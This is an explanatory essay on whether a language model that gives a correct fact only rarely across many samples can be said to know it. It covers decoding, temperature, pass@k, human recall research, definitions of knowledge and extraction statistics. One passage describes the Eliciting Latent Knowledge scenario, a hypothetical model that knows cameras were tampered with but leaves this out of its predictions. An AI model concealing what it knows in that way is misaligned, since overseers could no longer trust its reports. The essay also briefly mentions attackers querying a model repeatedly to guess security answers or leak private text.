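# When a language model produces a fact only rarely: knowledge and accessibility

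## How a model can hold a fact and seldom say it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts well how the text in a vast body of writing continues. In the process, the parameters come to hold many facts, such as birthplaces, authors, record labels and bus manufacturers. The model has no table listing these facts, so researchers mostly find out what it holds by asking it questions. They usually use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers from its parameters alone, without documents or search. This is difficult because the same model may give two different answers to the same question.

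Suppose we ask three models 128 times each, "In which city was the mathematician Emmy Noether born?" The first gives the correct answer, Erlangen, 120 times. The second gives it 20 times and mostly answers "Göttingen", where Noether did much of her best-known work. The third gives it once. Which of these models know where Noether was born?

Most people would say that the model with 120 correct answers out of 128 knows the fact, and would hesitate to say so of the model with 20. The model with one correct answer is harder to judge than it looks, because that result could arise in two ways. Its training text may have included a biography of Noether, from which it learned a real but weak association with Erlangen that its much stronger association with Göttingen usually overrides. Or it may have learned only that Noether was a German academic and be guessing among German university towns, in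 which case it would eventually answer Erlangen by chance.

The accessibility of a fact is how often the model gives the correct answer under stated sampling settings, here 120, 20 or 1 times in 128. A fact is stored if training left it recoverable in the parameters, whether or not the model states it when asked. The guess rate is how often a model without the fact would still answer correctly, from knowing what type of answer fits and which answers are common. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, counted correct answers in 128 samples in this way. They argue that when a model answers wrongly, the correct answer often lies in the low-probability tail, the answers to which the model gives a small but non-zero probability. They offer the count as a practical proxy for how readily the model produces a fact, not as proof of whether the model stores it. Whether a model with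 a low count can be said to know the fact depends partly on the definition of knowing, and researchers have proposed several.

### From token probabilities to answers

A model builds an answer out of tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Given the question and whatever it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a complete answer *a* to a question *q* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

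P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

In a made-up example, a model gives the opening token "Gött" a probability of 0.40 and "Er" 0.375. It always continues "Gött" with "ingen", and it continues "Er" with "langen" 80% of the time and "furt" 20% of the time. "Göttingen" then has a probability of 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, and "Erlangen" has 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.30. Other cities, including Erfurt, share the remaining 0.30.

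Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) calls it the simplest decoding strategy. Here it takes "Gött", then "ingen", every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and would yield "Erlangen" about 38 times in 128. A test that scores one greedy answer per question gives this model a zero, the same score it would give a model that assigned "Erlangen" no probability.

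Greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose the first token "M" has probability 0.45, split among "Munich" (0.27), "Mainz" and "Mannheim", while "Er" has probability 0.35 and leads only to "Erlangen". Greedy decoding picks "M" and ends at "Munich", although "Erlangen" is more probable. This happens, but it causes only a small part of the errors. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Greedy decoding got 21.2% right on average, and choosing the most probable complete answer from 1,000 samples got 22.3%. Most errors therefore occur because the model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one.

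One of their questions shows such a defeat in a real model. "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" is about a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. At that rate "Volvo" would turn up once or twice in 128 samples, so this case closely resembles the imagined model with one correct answer. It is not clean evidence of a stored fact, though, because the question contains the word "Volvo" and a model could simply repeat it.

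How often a rare answer appears also depends on settings that the experimenter chooses, mainly temperature. A temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and as *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.01, the right one appears about once in 100 draws at *T* = 1 and about once in 8,000 at *T* = 0.5. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a given total probability. With top-p at 0.9, the right token in this example can never appear, because the wrong token reaches that total alone.

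In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name words from their definitions. For the two smallest models they tested, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, or setting top-p to 0.9, led to more failures. So "1 in 128" describes a model together with its sampling settings, and a count at one temperature is a poor guide to the count at another.

### Grading and counting the samples

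To decide which of the 128 answers are right, researchers tend to use a grader, a second language model that compares each answer with a reference answer. Exact text matching soon fails, because "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both acceptable and a model may phrase either in several ways. Researchers also tend to sample answers rather than calculate accessibility directly from token probabilities, because the calculation would require adding up the probabilities of every acceptable wording.

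Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to grade answers. On a sample of 200, it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time and never accepted an answer they had rejected. For rare facts, avoiding false acceptances matters more than overall agreement, because a grader that wrongly passed one bad answer in a hundred would credit a model with about one correct answer in 128 even if all 128 were wrong.

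The usual summary of repeated samples is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The measure comes from code generation, where, as *PythonSaga* (2024) describes it, a problem counts as solved if at least one of the *k* programs passes every test. If a single sample is correct with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, and pass@k averages this chance over all the questions, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. For the question about Noether, taking each model's observed fraction as its true probability, the chances are these:

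| Correct answers in 128 | Chance with 1 sample | Chance with 16 samples | Chance with 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 16% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 12% | 63% |

With one sample the models could hardly look more different. With 128, the model that is right 16% of the time has become indistinguishable from the one that is right 94% of the time, and even the weakest succeeds more often than not. (It also fails 37% of the time, so a single count of one, or of zero, leaves a lot of room for luck.)

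A high pass@k is also less useful for facts than for code. A programmer can run the tests and keep the program that passes, but someone who wants to know where Noether was born has no such test to pick out one "Erlangen" among many other cities. In Gekhman and colleagues' results, a correct answer appeared somewhere in the pool of samples for 44.3% of questions, about twice the share that greedy decoding got right. Yet picking the most frequent answer in the pool raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.0%, because the correct answer was often outnumbered by a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues allow that some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

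### Parallels in human memory and language

Researchers who study language models have borrowed the vocabulary psychologists use to distinguish having a memory from producing it. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school pupils around Toronto and analysed the answers of 929 of them. A category name came before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and the pupils had to remember only the words. Immediately afterwards, half of each class received a sheet of blank numbered lines (free recall), and the other half received a sheet with the category names (cued recall).

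The cued pupils recalled more words on all nine types of list, although the difference on one of the short lists was not statistically significant. The gap was largest on the 48-word list with a separate category for every word, where seeing the category names raised recall by 19.8 words, or 126%. Both groups had been treated identically until the recall sheets were handed out, so they must have stored the same number of words on average. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were *available* in memory but not *accessible* without the right cue, and that failing to recall a word therefore cannot show that the memory of it is gone.

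A category name also makes guessing easier, since a pupil who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this using the 24-word list with four words to a category, which had the smallest of the significant differences. The cued pupils wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Based on norms for what people say when they hear a category name, about 0.16 of those words should have been correct by luck. The actual gain in correct words was 1.7, more than ten times as much. A claim that one correct answer in 128 reveals a stored fact needs the same comparison with an estimated guess rate. Tulving and Pearlstone also had an advantage over most people who study language models, because they had played the words themselves and knew the pupils had heard every word.

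Human recall also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list and then took three recall tests in a row. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests.

The most familiar case of an available but inaccessible memory is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot produce a word but feels sure of knowing it and expects to recall it at any moment. For *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "nepotism" and "sampan", to 56 students and produced 360 of these states. In the 233 cases where the word the student was seeking could be identified, the student guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. Students trying to recall "sextant" came up with "secant", "sextet" and "sexton". Chance is an unlikely explanation for such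 partial knowledge. To conclude that a student knew the word, Brown and McNeill required more than the feeling of knowing it. The student also had to recall it eventually, or recognise it on hearing it, without further teaching.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky draws a related distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of it. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of distraction and memory limits. Gekhman and colleagues cite this distinction, along with the tip-of-the-tongue state, when they ask whether models might have a similar gap between what they encode and what they generate. The comparison fits a model that gives 120 right answers and 8 wrong ones, because the errors do look like slips in performance. It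 fits less well when 127 answers are wrong and only one is right, because calling the wrong answers slips assumes the competence that is in question.

These are analogies, and most researchers who apply them to language models say so. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, use the human state as a motivating analogy and disclaim any shared mechanism. Xia and colleagues adopt Tulving's idea of availability without accessibility, but do not claim that the models they test have a human tip-of-the-tongue state. The human state is a subjective experience, as Cleary and Schwartz (2025) stress in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, and a count of samples does not measure experience. A person's state also changes while searching for a word, as one wrong candidate calls up another, and the person may find the word a minute later. Each of the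 128 samples starts afresh from the same parameters and the same question, and the answers differ only because of the random draws.

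## Definitions of knowing a fact, applied to a rare correct answer

Suppose the model that answered "Erlangen" once in 128 tries answered "Göttingen" in most of the other 127. Researchers' definitions of knowing a fact differ on whether this model knows it, partly because the researchers had different purposes. Some were comparing models, some were choosing training data, and some were measuring how much private text a model would leak.

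### One answer, or four grades

The simplest definition of knowing a fact is based on a single answer. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned it into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___." By their definition, a model knows the fact if it fills the gap correctly. The best model they tested was BERT-large, an early Google model that predicts missing words. Its answer counted as correct if it ranked the right word first in a list of about 21,000.

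On this definition, the model with one correct answer does not know where Noether was born. Neither does the model with 20, because "Göttingen" still ranks above "Erlangen". The size of the margin does not matter. For example, BERT-large failed on "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___" because it ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, second, even though their log-probabilities agree to the first decimal place.

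Petroni and colleagues argued that their test gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because some wordings of a fill-in-the-blank sentence work better than others and a model that gives a wrong first answer may still know the fact. They also pointed out that another program could use a correct answer that ranks high but not first. (*Inside-Out* similarly defines knowledge by how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones.) BERT-large put the right word first for 32% of about 34,000 Wikidata facts, in the top ten for about 60% and in the top hundred for about 80%. One could therefore say that it knew about a third of the facts or about four-fifths, depending on how far down the list a right answer still counts.

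A correct first answer can also be misleading evidence of knowledge. On the same facts, a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answers for the relation got 22% right. A model might also say that the actor Jean Marais spoke French only because his name looks French.

The 2024 survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, still uses the one-answer definition. It counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if the model's output belongs to the set of correct answers. Its notation treats the model as a function with a single output for each question, which works under greedy decoding. Under sampling, a model that rarely gives Noether's birthplace correctly would count as having mastered the fact on one draw but not on the next, so the definition needs to specify how many draws to take and how many must be correct.

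Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) supplied such a rule in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which came before *Inside-Out*. They wanted to know what happens when fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, includes facts that the model does not already have. They therefore first had to sort facts by whether the model already had them. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2 with ten different prompts, each of which included four solved questions of the same type. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5, giving 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

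The table lists their four classes. Its last column shows the model's accuracy on test questions from each class after fine-tuning on a natural mixture of all four, with training stopped at its best point.

| Class | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not considered | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not considered | 23% | 67.6% |
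| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | 1.8% |

A fact whose correct answer appears once in 128 samples at *T* = 1 would usually be classed as unknown, rather than weakly known, when tested with 160 samples at *T* = 0.5. Suppose that each town is a single token and that all 127 wrong answers were "Göttingen". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds against the correct answer, "Erlangen", from 127 to 1 to about 16,000 to 1, so 160 samples would include it only about 1% of the time. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over ten towns, the chance would still be only about 9%. Even a fact with an accessibility of 1 in 128 at *T* = 0.5 would not appear in any of the 160 samples 29% of the time, assuming that the ten prompts suit it equally well.

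When a fact is in the weakly known class, Gekhman and colleagues hold that the model "must have some association with the relevant fact". One of their examples casts doubt on this. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave greedy answers such as "film director" and "actor", while its samples included "musician" and the correct "journalist". A model whose training data never mentioned McGrew could produce the same answers by generating common occupations.

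Their counts for different types of question point the same way. Among the questions that greedy decoding never got right, sampling found the correct answer for 58% of those asking which country a place is in and 49% of those asking what type of music someone plays. For birthplaces the figure was 26%, and for spouses 25%. There are far fewer countries and genres than towns and possible spouses, so guessing would produce just this pattern. (It does not prove guessing, since a model may also pick up a place's country more easily than a person's birthplace.)

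The fine-tuning results are better evidence that the weakly known class includes facts the model holds. The test questions did not overlap with the training examples, so the model had to rely on what it already held, and it answered correctly nearly eight times as often for weakly known facts as for unknown ones. Easily guessed questions might account for part of that gap, but a second result is harder to explain by guessing at test time. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts from a single class until it had learned every one, then tested it on highly known facts. Its accuracy was 97.5% after training on maybe known facts, 73.5% after weakly known facts and 55.8% after unknown facts, so training on weakly known facts did less damage than training on unknown ones, but much more than training on maybe known ones.

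### The same fact in different words

A model can also pass on one wording of a question and fail on the next. In one example, Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, completed a sentence about William Shakespeare's job with "playwright" and one about the job of the "Swan of Avon", a nickname for Shakespeare, with "boatman". Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, take the example from their tests and propose a measure, KaRR, that combines many wordings and also allows for chance. Write *s* for the subject (Noether), *r* for the relation (place of birth) and *o* for the object (Erlangen). Then

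KaRR = P(o | s, r) / √(P(o | s) × P(o | r))

The numerator is the probability that the model names Erlangen when the text specifies both Noether and birthplace, averaged over different phrasings. The first term under the root is the probability of "Erlangen" when the text mentions Noether but doesn't specify what about her, so it could concern where she worked or whom she met. The second is the probability of "Erlangen" as the birthplace of people in general. A fact counts as known if KaRR exceeds 22. Dong and colleagues chose this threshold so that the share of facts known to GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, would match human raters' judgement on a sample of 200 facts.

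With a numerator of 1/128, KaRR exceeds 22 if the square root in the denominator is below about 1 in 2,800. Suppose the model produces "Erlangen" 1 time in 2,000 across assorted sentences about Noether and 1 time in 20,000 as a birthplace for people in general. KaRR is then about 49, and the model counts as knowing the fact. Suppose instead that it produces university towns in almost any sentence about Noether, so that the two figures are 1 in 150 and 1 in 5,000. KaRR falls to about 7, and the same correct answer no longer counts as knowledge. These figures are invented, but they show why the measure is attractive here. A rare answer can count as knowledge, but only if it is much rarer still when the question does not call for it.

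The ratio also causes trouble for answers that the model gives often. No probability exceeds 1, so even an answer that the model gives every time fails the test if the square root in the denominator is above 1/22, or about 4.5%. A model that always correctly says that a certain film comes from the United States might fail only because "United States" is a likely answer anyway. KaRR measures how much the subject and the relation raise the probability of the answer. An answer can therefore score highly and still be unreliable, although Dong and colleagues present KaRR as a measure of reliable knowledge.

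They also ran a test that bears on any rule that credits a model for a correct answer below the top of its list. For 14 relations, they replaced the true object of each fact with a common but false one and checked how many of these falsehoods GPT2-XL would count as "knowing". The result was 3.8% when only the first answer counted, 1.9% under KaRR, and 64.3% when any of the top ten answers counted. Popular wrong answers also turn up in large pools of samples, so the rule "known if it appears anywhere in 128 samples" would probably count many falsehoods as known too.

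### Belief, justification and luck

Philosophers have usually required more than a correct answer for knowledge, largely because a lucky guess is also correct. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sorts philosophers' accounts into five definitions and works out what each would require of a language model. Four of the five require the model to believe the fact, which Fierro and colleagues take to mean that it gives the fact high confidence relative to the alternatives. The model with one correct answer in 128 has most of its confidence in Göttingen, so it fails all four on the belief requirement. The other requirements matter mainly for models that answer correctly more often.

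On the first account, a model knows a fact if the fact is true and the model believes it, along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Strictly applied, the first account implies that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. A second, more practical account, which Fierro and colleagues associate with J. L. Austin, requires only that the belief probably lead to correct conclusions on relevant matters. The model meets this requirement because the rule about eggs holds for nearly all mammals.

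The third account adds justification, which for a model could be a sound chain of reasoning or a traceable source in the training data. The fourth, from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, requires the belief to come from intellectual virtue, which means that the believer aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. Zagzebski gives the example of a judge who does everything properly but convicts the wrong man on fabricated evidence. Someone has secretly swapped that man with the real killer, so the judge sentences the killer after all. The verdict is right by accident rather than because of the judge's virtue. Nobody has a settled test for anything like virtue in a model. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for separate mechanisms of recall and guessing, which a single answer of "Erlangen" can't distinguish.

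The fifth account treats knowledge as basic, not as something explained by belief or justification. Fierro and colleagues translate this as the fact being in the model's "knowledge bank". If the bank is whatever the parameters hold, the account is close to the idea of a stored fact, and the model with one correct answer could count as knowing the fact. If the bank is the model itself, the model knows whatever it outputs, so asserting something is the same as knowing it. Fierro and colleagues advise against that version, and they did not know of anyone who had found a separate component for knowledge inside a model.

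They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, on how far they agreed with each account. The virtue account had the most support, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing. Justified true belief came next, with 47% and 57%. The two groups differed on plain true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. The knowledge-bank account, the only one that could count the rare answer as knowledge, was the least popular, with 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreeing. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists.

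Colin Radford's *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966) gives a well-known argument that knowing a fact does not require any confidence in it. Radford describes Jean, now known to philosophers as the unconfident examinee, a French Canadian who insists that he knows no English history. When pressed to take a quiz, Jean gets some dates wrong but correctly answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603, though he thinks he is guessing. He then discovers that he once had to learn such dates at school. Radford concludes that Jean knew the date, although he was not sure of it and did not believe that he knew it.

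Jean's case is persuasive because he had learned the date and, when he had to give one answer, gave the right one. A model would be comparable if its training text included the fact and it put 10% of its probability on Erlangen and no more than 3% on any other town. Its confidence would be low, but its greedy answer would be right. The model that says "Göttingen" is more like a Jean who had offered 127 other years along with his one 1603. His schooling might then persuade us that some trace of the date remained, but hardly that he knew it. Radford's example weakens the case for requiring confidence, but still allows us to require that the right answer be the most likely one.

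### Reliable ability and latent knowledge

One can avoid the word "know" and ask what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model is capable of something when it "would reliably succeed" at it if it "tried". (The quotation marks around "tried" are theirs; they do not assume that models are agents.) To test this, an evaluator has to specify a set of queries and what counts as success on each. If the task is to state where Noether was born, one success in 128 is not reliable in any ordinary sense.

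The verdict depends on the task. If the same model were sampled 500 times, "Erlangen" would appear among its answers with a probability of 98%, so the model can reliably produce a list of 500 answers that includes the right one. That is a capability, though a much less useful one. Harding and Sharadin also identify a model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the sampling procedure as part of the conditions it runs under. So a failure at one temperature counts against the model only under those conditions, and the same parameters might do better under others.

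Recent work on training uses similar ideas. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability of success. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the upper one the model can solve the task reliably, which rules out "lucky guesses". A probability of 1/128 would normally fall between the two, where outcomes vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions. It warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed item, and the same reasoning applies to diagnosing a strength from one success. This approach is hard to apply to individual facts, because questions about other mathematicians' birthplaces may show how good the model is at birthplaces without showing whether it knows this one.

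At the opposite extreme, some researchers define knowledge without reference to how often it shows up in answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show. If someone tampered with a camera so that everything looked fine, the model might work out that this had happened and use the information to predict the reassuring picture. It would then "know" about the tampering, even though nothing in its predictions revealed it, and the problem is to get it to report what it knows.

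Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge* reproduces the abstract of a talk in which Christiano describes latent knowledge more exactly, as knowledge that a system builds up during training because it helps reduce prediction error. For instance, a video model may infer the positions and speeds of objects in order to predict the next frame. On this view, a weak link between Noether and Erlangen could be latent knowledge if it improved the model's predictions of biographical text, even if it rarely showed up in answers. But a habit of placing German academics in university towns would also improve those predictions, and although that habit is knowledge of a kind, it is not knowledge of where Noether was born.

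The original proposal was not designed for such a case. The Alignment Research Center describes its goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly, and Christiano's abstract limits these to cases with little doubt about what the model knows. Where Noether was born is a straightforward question, but we have a great deal of doubt about what this model knows. Calling the fact "latent" assumes that the model has it, and someone would first have to show that.

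The verdicts so far are these:

| Definition | Does one correct answer in 128 count? |
|---|---|
| Filling the gap correctly (Petroni and colleagues) | No, because "Göttingen" ranks first |
| Four grades (Gekhman and colleagues) | Weakly known if any of the 160 samples is correct, otherwise unknown |
| KaRR above 22 (Dong and colleagues) | Yes, if "Erlangen" is rare enough when the question does not call for it |
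| The four accounts that require belief (Fierro and colleagues) | No, because the model's confidence is elsewhere |
| Being in the knowledge bank (Fierro and colleagues) | Yes, if the parameters hold the fact |
| Reliable success (Harding and Sharadin) | No, for giving a single answer under these settings |
| Latent knowledge (Christiano and colleagues) | Yes, if training built up this fact and not merely a habit of guessing |

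### How many attempts it takes

Under one definition from research on memorisation, a text can count as extractable even if the model rarely produces it. Researchers in this field worry that a model may reproduce parts of its training text, such as private emails or phone numbers. They usually test for this by giving the model the beginning of a training text and checking whether its greedy continuation matches the original exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, objected that real users can sample and can ask more than once. They call a text (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent queries produce the exact continuation at least once with probability at least *p*, under stated sampling settings.

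The number of queries follows from the probability *q* that a single query succeeds. As with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^n. Setting this equal to *p* gives

(1 − q)^n = 1 − p

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

rounded up to a whole number. For *q* = 1/128 and *p* = 0.95, this is log(0.05) / log(127/128), or about 382 queries. An even chance of success takes 89 queries, and a 99% chance takes 588. So, if we apply the definition to short answers, "Erlangen" is (382, 0.95)-extractable from the model with one correct answer, taking 1/128 as the true probability. It is not (128, 0.95)-extractable, because 128 queries succeed only 63% of the time.

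Hayes and colleagues calculated *q* in a single pass instead of running all these queries. They were looking for one exact continuation, so they could multiply the probabilities of its tokens. They took 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, gave models the first 50 tokens of each and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, an open research model whose training data included the collection. With unlimited attempts, the rate rose to 9.04%. In one example from a larger Pythia model, the continuation had a probability of 16.2%, but greedy decoding missed it because one of its tokens was only the second most likely. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

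With enough attempts, a model might also produce a text it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues checked for this by running the same test on 10,000 emails from a different collection, which they used as unseen text. Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the text within 500,000 queries for 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. A rare success on 50 exact tokens is therefore good evidence of memorisation.

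A rare success on the name of a town is much weaker evidence. A model that picked at random from 200 towns, one of them Erlangen, would have a *q* of 1/200 and would reach a 95% chance of success in 598 queries, which is not very different from 382. The formula treats the two models the same way because it takes *q* as given, whatever the reason for it. Hayes and colleagues could use such a permissive definition because their texts were long enough to make the guess rate tiny.

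### Letting the purpose set the threshold

Hayes and colleagues recommend no values for *n* and *p* because, they argue, the right choice depends on what is at stake, and a leaked stock phrase matters less than a leaked phone number. The case for treating knowledge of facts the same way is fairly strong, because nothing special happens to a model at 1 in 128 or at a KaRR of 22, and people who use the same model for different things can tolerate very different error rates.

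If someone asks a model where Noether was born and takes the first answer, *n* is 1. For that person, a model that is right once in 128 times is practically no more useful than one that never produces the right answer. It is arguably worse than having no answer, since the wrong answer "Göttingen" is plausible enough to go unquestioned.

A rare correct answer is much more useful to someone who can check answers. Hayes and colleagues mention a hacker who tests credit card numbers. For this hacker, a valid number is as useful on the hundredth query as on the first. The same is true for someone trying to get past a security question about a person's city of birth. A few hundred queries to a model cost little. This attacker is limited by the number of guesses the website allows before it locks the account, so the rank of the right city among the model's distinct answers matters more than its frequency.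 If the right city is "Erlangen" and it is the model's third most common answer, three guesses are enough, even if the model answers "Göttingen" a hundred times as often.

Someone assessing risk before a model's release has to draw conclusions from an absence of correct answers, which the formula allows when used in reverse. If 382 samples contain no leak, the assessor can reject, at the 95% level, a leak probability of 1/128 or more. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes about three million samples without a leak. Hayes and colleagues suggest matching the threshold to the number of queries an attacker could make, which the company running the model can also limit.

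The main objection is that knowledge seems to be a property of the model, but the threshold is chosen by whoever is asking. If the threshold decides what the model knows, the model can lose a fact because a website allows fewer guesses, without any change to its parameters. Studies that use different thresholds also cannot be compared. And if *n* can be arbitrarily large, every answer with a non-zero probability becomes extractable, including the false ones. The model with one correct answer would then "know" that Noether was born in Göttingen, in Erlangen and in every other town on its list.

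These objections apply to using a threshold to define knowledge, but a threshold can still be useful in practice. Whether a fact is accessible enough depends on somebody's needs, so that person should set *n* and *p*. No choice of *n* and *p* can settle whether the fact is stored, because that depends on what training did to the parameters. In the attacker's case, if the model is merely listing German university towns, the attacker could have copied the same list from an encyclopedia and gains nothing from the model even when one of the guesses works. The model leaks information only if it ranks the right town higher than general knowledge would.

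## What a count of correct samples can and cannot establish

When a model answers correctly in 1 of 128 samples, the count gives an estimate of the probability that the next sample will be correct. That estimate may be far off because it is based on only one success. More samples would make it more accurate, but even an exact probability would not show why the model sometimes answers correctly. The cause could be a faint memory of the fact or a good guess.

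### How much a small count pins down

If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of correct answers *c* in *n* samples follows the binomial distribution:

P(c) = C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose *c* samples out of *n*. For *c* = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, so a fact with a rate of 1% fails to appear in 128 samples with probability 0.99^128, or about 28%. Setting (1 − p)^128 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of 2.3%, so at the 95% level a count of zero in 128 samples is consistent with any rate from 0 to about 1 in 43.

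| Correct answers in 128 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.02% to 4.3% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 5.5% |
| 20 | 10% to 23% |
| 120 | 88% to 97% |

The interval for zero puts all of its 5% error on one side, and the others split it between both sides. The models with 20 and 120 correct answers clearly differ from each other and from the model with one. But the model with one could easily have scored zero or two, and the upper end of its interval is more than 200 times the lower end. The relative standard error of a rare count c is about 1/√c, so measuring a rate near 1 in 128 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 correct answers, or nearly 13,000 samples.

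This matters when researchers sort questions by their counts of correct answers. If a model produces a fact at a true rate of 1%, there is a 28% chance that the count is zero, a 59% chance that it is one or two, and a 14% chance that it is three or more. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues, who draw boundaries at these counts, excluded questions with one or two correct answers because such counts are hard to tell from noise.

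Sorting questions by their number of correct samples also makes the model appear to change when it has not. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions have a true rate of 0.1% and the other 200 have a true rate of 1%. In a first round of 128 samples per question, about 759 questions get no correct answers and about 162 get exactly one. In a second round of 128 from the same model, the questions that scored zero average 0.21 correct answers, and 16% of them have at least one. The questions that scored one average 0.64, and 61% of them have none. Both groups move toward the overall average of 0.36, an effect called regression to the mean, because their first-round scores were partly due to luck that does not carry over to the second round.

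If someone had fine-tuned the model between the two rounds, the questions that scored zero would have seemed to benefit. A simple way to guard against this error is to sort the questions using one batch of samples and take the "before" measurement from a fresh batch.

### Estimating pass@k from the count

One natural way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed fraction c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this comes out too low on average, and proposed what is now the standard formula:

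pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The denominator is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* samples, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick *k* that are all wrong. The ratio is the chance that *k* samples drawn from the pool without replacement are all wrong. If fewer than *k* samples are wrong, every pick includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

With a single correct answer, the formula simplifies to k/n. One correct answer in 128 therefore gives an estimate of 12.5% for 16 samples, 50% for 64 and 100% for 128. The 100% looks far too high for an individual question, since a second round of 128 could easily contain no correct answer, but it makes sense as part of an average. Among questions whose true rate is exactly 1 in 128, about 37% have no correct answers in the first round and get an estimate of 0, while the rest get an estimate of 1. The average is 63%, which is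 the true pass@128. Putting the observed fractions into the simpler formula gives an average of only 47%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds the same bias in simulations, and draws many more samples than the largest *k* it needs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that for a trustworthy estimate, the samples must be independent and *n* should be reasonably large relative to *k*. When *n* equals *k*, the formula is still right on average, but the estimate for each question is either 0 or 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates *p* directly for a model that labels images, so 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the exact pass@k.

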